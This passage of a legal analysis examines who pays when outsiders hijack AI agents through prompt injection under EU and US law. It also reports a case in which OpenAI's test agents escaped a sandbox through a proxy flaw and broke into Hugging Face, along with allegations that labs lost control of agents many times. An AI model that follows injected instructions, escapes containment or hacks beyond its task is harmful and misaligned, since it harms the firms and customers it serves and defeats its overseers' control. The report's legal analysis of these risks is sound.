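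A court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, and doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. This could be decisive when a model follows a hidden instruction only 2% of the time and replaying the attack proves nothing. The defendant can try to rebut each presumption.

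Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals set a lower threshold than "excessive" difficulty. A lower threshold would help victims, but the directive aims for uniform rules and doesn't expressly allow one, so courts may have to decide whether it is lawful.

### What the directive leaves out

The directive covers only damage suffered by people, not companies. It compensates death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for work and data used even partly for work. If the woman also sold prints of her deleted photographs, she might get nothing for losing them.

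The recitals also rule out claims for purely financial loss or invasion of privacy, and leave data leaks to data-protection law. If a stranger tricked the woman's assistant into sending him €3,000, she probably couldn't claim under the directive, although she could if the attack had destroyed her photographs. The directive therefore offers little help to people whose agents are used to steal their money or confidential information.

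It also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. OpenClaw could fall under this exemption, depending on how its contributors supply it. A company that built OpenClaw into a commercial product would still be liable for defects in the OpenClaw code.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have made some fault-based claims easier to prove, for companies as well as individuals. A firm would still have had to show that a supplier was at fault, and the easier rules of proof would not have covered claims under a contract. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

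### When the new rules start

The Product Liability Directive applies to products first supplied in the EU after 8 December 2026. Many guides give the original text's date of 9 December, but the Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* moved it by a day. Products already on the market stay under the old rules unless somebody substantially modifies them. A software update can count as a substantial modification, so giving an older assistant a new model might bring it under the new directive if the change raised the risk in a way the developer hadn't foreseen in the original risk assessment.

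Member states have to write the directive into national law before people can rely on it against a company. At least four of the 27 had done so by early December 2026. Reed Smith counted Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania in August, and Germany published its law on 27 October. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) counted only Hungary and Croatia in November. It listed Lithuania as having only started, but Reed Smith gives the date of the Lithuanian parliament's vote and the number of the act. Eversheds also described the deadline as two months away, so its count probably predates the German law.

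Other states may have finished during the autumn, but some will be late. According to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026), the Swedish bill that a parliamentary committee backed in November would take effect on 1 January 2027. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, though its government still expected to meet the deadline.

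### Security by design as a legal duty

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) makes security by design a legal requirement, whereas CISA's pledge is voluntary. The Act applies to hardware and software that connect to a device or network. Manufacturers must assess the risks and design the product to address them, with secure default settings, protection against unauthorised access and as few openings for attackers as possible. The product must also limit the damage when an attack succeeds. An assistant that runs outside its sandbox by default, with all its owner's permissions, would be hard to justify under these rules. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

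The Act also requires manufacturers to supply products without known exploitable vulnerabilities. Manufacturers apply this requirement on the basis of a risk assessment, so regulators may accept a model that is sometimes fooled if the rest of the agent limits the damage. Taken literally, without the risk assessment, the requirement might ban every agent that reads text from strangers.

Manufacturers must check that components from other companies don't compromise the product's security, and must tell a component's maker if they find a vulnerability in it. If an injection counts as a vulnerability in the model, an agent developer that discovers one will have to report it to the model's vendor. The industry's responsibility schemes don't include a duty to report attacks, and this requirement would supply part of one.

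These duties apply from 11 December 2027, but the Act's reporting rules already apply. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product, and to send a fuller notice within 72 hours. They must also inform affected users, and the rules cover products already on the market. A researcher's demonstration doesn't trigger these rules, so a company can still repair a flaw like those in the GitHub agents without a public warning if it has no evidence that attackers have used it.

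How a supplier provides an agent makes a large difference under the Act:

| Agent | Product Liability Directive | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Program on the user's computer, supported by its maker's servers | Covered | Covered, including servers the program needs to work |
| Website only | Covered | Generally not covered |
| Agent that a firm builds for its own use | Covered, with the firm as manufacturer | Not covered, because nobody puts it on the market |
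| Free open-source agent supplied outside commercial activity | Not covered | Generally not covered |

The accounts assistant would fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act if its developer sold it only as a website. Another EU law, the NIS2 Directive, requires many cloud providers to manage security risks and report serious incidents, but it regulates how they run their services and doesn't impose the Act's product requirements. Since many companies sell business agents as online services, this exclusion is a serious gap in Europe's main law on security by design.

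### The AI Act

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets security requirements for high-risk systems and for the largest general-purpose models. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, explain that most agents count as AI systems but aren't necessarily high-risk. An agent is high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products or a safety component of one, or if its intended use is in a listed area such as education or the administration of justice. An agent that screens job applicants would normally be high-risk, but one that processes invoices almost certainly wouldn't be.

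A high-risk system must resist outsiders who try to change its behaviour or output, including through inputs designed to cause the model to make mistakes. That description fits prompt injection well. But in 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products.

Since August 2025, vendors of the largest models, those that pose "systemic risk", have had to test them against attacks and protect both the models and the computers that hold them. The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The duty to protect mainly concerns model theft and tampering, so a vendor could comply while its customers' agents still followed hidden instructions. Gardhouse and colleagues note that a voluntary code of practice for these vendors requires much more, including extensive measures against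 misuse.

The Act also requires companies to share information with each other. Vendors of general-purpose models must document their models' abilities and limits for companies that build on those models. The maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the maker needs to comply.

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this is enough for agents. They argue that agents widen the gaps in knowledge between model vendors, system makers and deployers, and that disclosure by providers doesn't solve the "many hands" problem, in which responsibility is split among so many parties that nobody has a full view. With the accounts assistant, for example, the vendor could document how often its model follows injected instructions, and the developer could describe the assistant's tools. But the danger also depends on the ledger login, which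 the firm chooses after both documents are finished.

They also criticise the Act for assuming that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release, relying on intermittent oversight by regulators who lack resources, and paying relatively little attention to malicious misuse. Their criticism is persuasive for a general-purpose agent that keeps gaining tools, but less so for an accounts assistant that does the same few jobs every day. The high-risk rules haven't applied long enough, if at all, for anyone to judge them by their results.

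### If the firm loses a payment

Suppose the stranger's invoice diverts a payment meant for Harlow Paper. The firm can't claim under the Product Liability Directive because it is a company and its loss is financial. The AI Act's high-risk rules don't apply, and neither does the Cyber Resilience Act if the assistant is only a website. If the assistant also includes a program that staff install, regulators could eventually order the developer to fix it or pay a fine, but the firm still wouldn't get its money back.

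That leaves the firm with its contract and national negligence law, which the directive doesn't displace. National law can override some vendor terms. German courts, for instance, apply fairness rules to standard terms even between businesses, and generally don't let a supplier exclude liability for gross negligence. This helps only if German law governs the contract and the firm can prove gross negligence. In an ordinary case, the limits on what the firm can recover still apply.

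### If a customer's data leaks

Suppose the mailbox also contains refund requests, and a hidden instruction gets the assistant to email a customer's name, address and bank details to a stranger. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whether the assistant is a website or an installed program. The firm is the "controller" because it decides why and how to use the data. If the agent developer hosts the assistant for the firm, the developer is usually a "processor" acting on the firm's behalf.

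The firm must already have taken security measures that suit the risk, and built data protection into its systems and default settings. It has to notify the data-protection authority within 72 hours of learning about the leak, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to the customer is high, the firm must tell the customer too. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notice to the authority only for high-risk breaches. The developer has to inform the firm without undue delay when it discovers a leak, and the firm may need the developer's logs to find out whose data the assistant sent.

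The customer can claim compensation for financial loss and for distress. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a similar case in which hackers had stolen personal data from Bulgaria's tax agency. It held that the controller must prove its security measures were appropriate, though a successful attack doesn't prove they were inadequate. A controller can't escape liability merely because criminals caused the leak, and a person's well-founded fear that someone will misuse the data can count as harm.

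The firm would therefore have to explain why an assistant that read strangers' email could also read customers' bank details and send them to any address. It would have a much better answer if a policy engine had restricted where the assistant could send email, or if refund requests had gone to a separate mailbox. Poor security could also bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

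The developer is liable to the customer only if it broke the GDPR's rules for processors or ignored the firm's lawful instructions. If both companies are responsible for the harm, the customer can claim the full amount from either, and the one that pays can seek the other's share. The model vendor may be a processor too, if it handles the email for the developer. If the vendor and the developer both met their duties and the firm gave the assistant too much access, the firm alone would have to compensate the customer.

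## What United States law says about a breached agent

The United States has no federal statute on liability for AI agents, as Dickinson Wright points out. Victims must rely on older rules about carelessness, defective products, hacking, contracts and deceptive business practices, many of which vary from state to state. No American court appears to have decided who pays when an outsider breaches an agent. But courts have dealt with email fraud and stolen data for years, and those cases give some idea of how they might rule.

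Suppose the firm with the accounts assistant is American, and the stranger's invoice has diverted $500,000 meant for Harlow Paper. The firm probably still owes Harlow Paper the money. In 2018 a federal appeals court considered a similar dispute between two car dealers, Beau Townsend Ford and Don Hinds Ford. A hacker got into the seller's email and sent the buyer false bank details, and the buyer paid him more than $700,000 for 20 vehicles. The court said the outcome could depend on whether either dealer's carelessness had contributed to the fraud, and sent the case back for trial. That reasoning might help the firm if the stranger sent the invoice from Harlow Paper's own email account, but probably not if he simply forged it. If the firm does have to pay Harlow Paper, its best hope is to recover the money from the agent developer or the model vendor.

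### Negligence

To win a negligence claim against the developer, the firm must prove that the developer owed it a duty of reasonable care, that the developer failed to meet that duty, and that the failure caused a kind of loss the law compensates.

Foreseeability should be easy to establish. Vendors publish the rates at which their models follow hidden instructions, so a developer can hardly claim to be surprised when one does. Reasonable care is harder to define. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) reports a warning from the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit that what counts as reasonable care today may look negligent once industry standards become established. Published guidance could help establish those standards sooner, but a developer could also use it against the firm using the agent. The developer could show the jury the Five Eyes agencies' advice to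 keep agents away from sensitive tasks, and ask why the firm had connected one to its supplier ledger.

The developer could also blame the stranger, whose crime came between the developer's mistake and the loss. American courts generally reject this argument when the risk of such a crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken lock may have to compensate a tenant for a burglary. An assistant that reads email from strangers needs protection because some strangers are criminals, so the developer's argument looks weak unless nobody had reason to expect that kind of attack. States differ on whether a jury may assign part of the fault to a criminal nobody can find. Where it may, the victim can lose that part of its compensation.

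The biggest obstacle is probably the economic loss rule. In most states, a victim generally can't use negligence law to recover a financial loss that doesn't result from injury or property damage. Courts expect parties who have a contract to rely on it, and where there is no contract, they worry that one mistake could lead to an unlimited number of claims. A diverted payment is this kind of loss, so the rule could defeat the firm's claims against both the developer, with which it has a contract, and the vendor, with which it may not.

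The rule has exceptions. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), employees of a hospital group sued it after hackers stole their personal data and used it to file false tax returns. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that the employer had a duty to protect the data it collected and stored on internet-connected computers, and that the hackers' crime didn't remove this duty. It also let the employees claim their financial losses, because the duty didn't come from a contract. People whose details leaked through the accounts assistant could make much the same argument against the firm in Pennsylvania. The firm would find it harder to use the argument against the developer, because most of the developer's duties to the firm come from a contract.

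Even without the economic loss rule, negligence law covers only harm that reasonable care would have prevented. Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that agents pose to third parties. The paper is about rogue agents, but prompt injection raises the same difficulty. If the vendor and the developer both took reasonable care and an attacker got through anyway, neither was negligent, and the loss stays with the firm.

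### Whether an agent is a product

Product liability can make a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defect without proof of carelessness. It developed for physical goods, and American courts have long disagreed about whether it applies to software.

The best-known ruling on AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida let her product liability claims proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions in the chatbot's messages. It also let her pursue Google on the theory that Google had supplied a component. Dickinson Wright sees the case as a sign that courts are starting to treat AI systems as products under product liability law. But the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective, and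 other courts don't have to follow the ruling.

The court's distinction applies fairly well to a breached agent. A harness that mixes an invoice with the firm's instructions is a feature of the software, regardless of what the model then writes. In many states, a victim who sues over a design must also show that a reasonable alternative would have prevented the harm. The firm could offer a step that verifies the payee as that alternative. Against the model vendor, it might have to point to a competitor's model with a much lower failure rate.

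However, the economic loss rule also applies to product liability, so a firm that has only lost money usually can't recover it through such a claim, even if the assistant was plainly defective. Someone whose home assistant deleted their photographs might recover if the court agreed that the photographs were property. The new European directive expressly covers destroyed data, but the question is still unsettled in the United States.

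The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill, would settle part of the dispute by classifying AI systems as products, so that people could bring product liability claims when the systems cause harm (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*).

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The stranger has probably broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking law. It prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, and it lets victims sue if they lost at least $5,000. The stranger might argue that he never logged in to anything, and no court seems to have decided whether sending an email that steers somebody else's agent counts as access.

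In March 2026 a federal court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity's shopping agent, which had been logging in to customers' Amazon accounts at the customers' request. PYMNTS reports that the court found the customers' permission wasn't enough without Amazon's. The case is now before a federal appeals court. If access depends on the computer owner's permission, as the ruling suggests, the stranger can't rely on the assistant's valid login, because the firm never let him use it.

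According to Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 directs the attorney general to prioritise enforcement against anyone who uses AI to access a computer illegally. The order does little for a firm that can't find the person who breached its agent.

The firm can't easily use the CFAA against the developer or the vendor, because neither intended the intrusion. The Act also expressly bars civil claims for the negligent design or manufacture of hardware, software or firmware, so the firm can't use it to sue the developer for building the assistant carelessly. And the Act defines loss mainly as the cost of investigating, repairing and going without a computer, so the $500,000 might not count towards the threshold.

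Lawyers disagree more about companies whose own agents break into other people's systems. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, quotes Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, as saying he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge" under the present law. Prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and nobody at these companies told an agent to hack anyone. Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and cybersecurity attorney, replies that only the first company this happened to could claim not to have known. He thinks that after several such incidents, another one is at least "knowing".

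Mondaq suggests a different route, through a provision covering anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage. Running a model skilled at hacking with its safeguards off might be reckless. But the provision still requires the access to be intentional, and recklessness is enough only for the damage.

Mondaq also cites two precedents. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program had spread across university, government and military computers without his further direction. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a court accepted that a carmaker might have acted intentionally when its remote software update caused unintended damage. Neither case helps the firm much, because both defendants deliberately sent code to other people's machines, and a developer that sells an accounts assistant to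 a willing customer has not done that.

### Contracts and consumer protection

The firm has a contract with the developer, but its disclaimers and liability cap would probably leave the firm with most of the loss. The agent can also commit the firm to new contracts. Dickinson Wright notes that under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, "electronic agents" can make binding contracts that no person has reviewed. If the stranger's hidden paragraph got the assistant to order €9,000 of paper from an honest supplier, the supplier could argue that the order was valid. The firm would argue that it had authorised the assistant to place the firm's orders, not a stranger's.

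Contracts give suppliers less protection against the public. PYMNTS quotes Frankfurt Kurnit's view that agreements between businesses and vendors "do not bind consumers or regulators", and that courts may scrutinise a disclaimer by a company that designed or controlled the agent. Hill (2026), in the legal news service Law360, reports that a senior enforcement attorney for New York State gave a similar warning at a banking event on 18 November. The attorney said that an agent's terms of service might not fully shield its makers if it mishandles users' money, and that consumers could possibly sue under product liability law.

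That warning should worry companies that sell payment agents to the public, but a consumer whose agent paid a thief would still have to overcome the economic loss rule. A deception claim under a state consumer-protection law might be easier, because many of these laws cover financial loss. The consumer could bring one if the seller had advertised its agent as safe from manipulation.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act against unfair and deceptive business practices. Dickinson Wright explains that these can include poor data security and exaggerated claims about an AI system's safety. The FTC can pursue a company even when criminals caused the harm. In 2015 a federal appeals court let it proceed against the hotel group Wyndham over weak security, although outside hackers had stolen the customers' card details. *Wyndham* is therefore a closer match for a breached agent than anything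 yet decided about AI. However, the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind, and an order to improve security doesn't repay the firm.

Business customers may get little from these laws. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, for instance, a private claimant can ask for an injunction and the return of money the defendant took from it. The firm might get its subscription fees back, but not the $500,000, which went to the stranger.

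If customers' personal data leaks, state law requires the firm to notify them. Some may be able to sue without proving a financial loss. California lets its residents claim a fixed sum of roughly $100 to $800 each when poor security at a large enough business exposes certain kinds of data. A leak that affected 10,000 Californians could cost a firm at least $1 million, and the liability cap in its contract with the developer wouldn't reduce what it owed them.

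### What California's AB 316 changes

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule covers every company behind the accounts assistant, so the vendor can't use this defense, nor can the firm use it against Harlow Paper.

The statute leaves all other defences open. A defendant may still present evidence that it didn't cause the harm, that it couldn't have foreseen it, or that somebody else was at fault. The statute also doesn't create a new right to sue, so the victim still has to prove negligence, a defect or some other wrong.

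AB 316 removes the excuse that an agent acted on its own, but when an agent is breached, the remaining excuses matter much more. The developer can say that a criminal manipulated the assistant, that the vendor's model should have resisted, and that the firm gave the assistant a ledger login it didn't need. All three may be partly true. The law probably has more effect when an agent does damage with no attacker involved, since the company then has fewer people to blame.

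### The Hugging Face intrusion and the suits against OpenAI

The first big lawsuits over agents concern damage of that second kind. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards, in a sandbox whose only link to the outside was a proxy made by another company. According to Mondaq, the models found a flaw in the proxy on 9 July, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's live systems two days later. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before anyone had publicly connected it to OpenAI. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, says OpenAI reported on 21 July that its agents were responsible. The firm adds that the research organisation METR later found that about 700 agents carried out the attack. According to City & State PA (2026), a coalition of state attorneys general told OpenAI in August that it might have broken consumer-protection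 and data-privacy laws.

Three suits now raise the question of OpenAI's responsibility for its agents:

| Who sued | Main legal basis | What the suit seeks or argues | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida's attorney general | Deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability, misrepresentation and public nuisance | Penalties, damages and limits on new models | Request for a temporary injunction, November 2026 |
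| LASST, a nonprofit | California's computer-access and unfair-competition laws | OpenAI can't escape responsibility by blaming an AI | OpenAI is contesting it, November 2026 |
| California's attorney general | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Injunctions, repayment, surrender of profits and penalties | No ruling as of mid-November 2026 |

Florida's suit began before the intrusion and originally concerned chatbot safety. PPC Land (2026) reports that the state filed it on 1 June against OpenAI companies and Sam Altman, the chief executive, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General's Office accused them of putting speed and commercial gain ahead of users' safety, and of selling a chatbot that encourages self-harm and violence. By November the state was also relying on agents' behaviour. Dickinson Wright quotes the state's allegation that AI developers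 were looking into tens of thousands of cases in which their products bypassed guardrails, escaped sandboxes or the like. Florida wants the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards that a third party has approved.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST) based its hacking case on California's equivalent of the CFAA, which also generally requires knowing conduct. In its defence, OpenAI points to the technical report it published, its decision to slow development, and a model it held back for not meeting its safety standards.

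California's case is the broadest. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public" by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that, by the state's account, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these are incidents the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. The state seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted only 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI, so the injunction and the claim on its profits matter far more. OpenAI's spokesman told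 the Associated Press, in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that the state seemed to be singling the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

These suits are an imperfect guide to cases about a breached agent because no outsider hijacked OpenAI's agents. OpenAI trained the models, built the test, reduced the safeguards and ran the agents, so the court won't have to divide responsibility among a vendor, a developer and a deployer. Hugging Face wasn't relying on OpenAI's software when the agents attacked it, whereas the firm chose its assistant and accepted the contract that came with it. States brought two of the three suits, and they can seek penalties and injunctions without having lost a payment themselves.

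Johnson quotes Paul Ohm, a law professor, who told a Senate hearing that the reports on the intrusion would read like a criminal indictment if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". If you made the same substitution in the invoice fraud, the account would describe an employee deceived by a swindler. Her employer might have trained or supervised her badly, but the swindler would still be the one who committed the crime.

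Some of the arguments in California's lawsuit against OpenAI could also apply to a breached agent. The state says the intrusion was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A victim of prompt injection could similarly argue that a developer knew a model was easy to trick and still connected it to a payment system without a payee check. A ruling that misleading statements about safety are an unfair practice would also apply to a vendor that exaggerated its model's resistance to attack.

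### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October 2026 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a bill to extend the CFAA to the companies behind agents. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes different tests for two groups:

- An operator would be liable if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage or loss by hacking.
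- A developer would be liable, in criminal as well as civil law, if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

The attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to stop operators and developers from committing, attempting or conspiring to commit hacking offences.

The test for developers is the bigger change, because "had reason to know" and "reasonable safeguards" are close to the language of negligence, and the CFAA currently rules out civil claims for negligent software design. Murphy wants the heads of big AI companies to face prison if they don't develop responsibly, which is a severe penalty for something a developer only had reason to know.

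The test for operators is less clear, because recklessness in law usually means being aware of a risk and ignoring it, which software can't do. In a newspaper article quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley described the test differently, saying that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". Under that version, a court would examine the firm's conduct, which courts already know how to do.

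Neither senator's published remarks address agents hijacked by outsiders. Suppose a stranger took over a firm's coding agent and used it to attack another company. The agent's developer would know that it could hack, so the bill could well apply if the developer had left out reasonable protection against hijacking. The firm might also be liable if it had been reckless, for instance by giving the agent unrestricted network access. The bill applies much less clearly to the invoice fraud, because the assistant only edited a ledger that it had permission to edit, and its developer had little reason to think it could hack.

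The bill also faces political obstacles, since President Trump has repeatedly rejected new regulation of AI. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that another proposal, Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Despite its name, Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act is a separate bill, and its full title refers to access and "nondiscriminatory transfer".

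### Questions no court has decided

If the firm sued the developer and the vendor over the $500,000, the result could depend on several questions that American courts have yet to answer about a breached agent:

| Undecided question | An answer that would help the firm | An answer that would help the suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Does a supplier owe a duty that is independent of its contract? | Yes, because the supplier alone controls how the agent treats strangers' text | No, because the firm could have negotiated for protection or bought another product |
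| Is a business agent a product? | Yes, including when the customer rents it online | No, it is a service |
| Is a model defective if it sometimes follows hidden instructions? | Yes, if a safer model was available at a similar price | No, because every model does |
| Does a valid login make the stranger's changes authorised? | No, so insurance against unauthorised access may pay | Yes, so the loss looks like the firm's own mistake |
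| How should a jury divide the fault? | Mostly to the company that left out the payee check | Mostly to the stranger, or to the firm for its excessive permissions |

*Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question.

Courts may be slow to answer these questions. A firm that can recover only 12 months' fees has little reason to pay for years of litigation, and a supplier that expects to lose can settle, as the companies in *Garcia* did. The first useful ruling may therefore come in a lawsuit over an insurer's refusal to pay, or in one brought by a large group of people whose data an agent has leaked.
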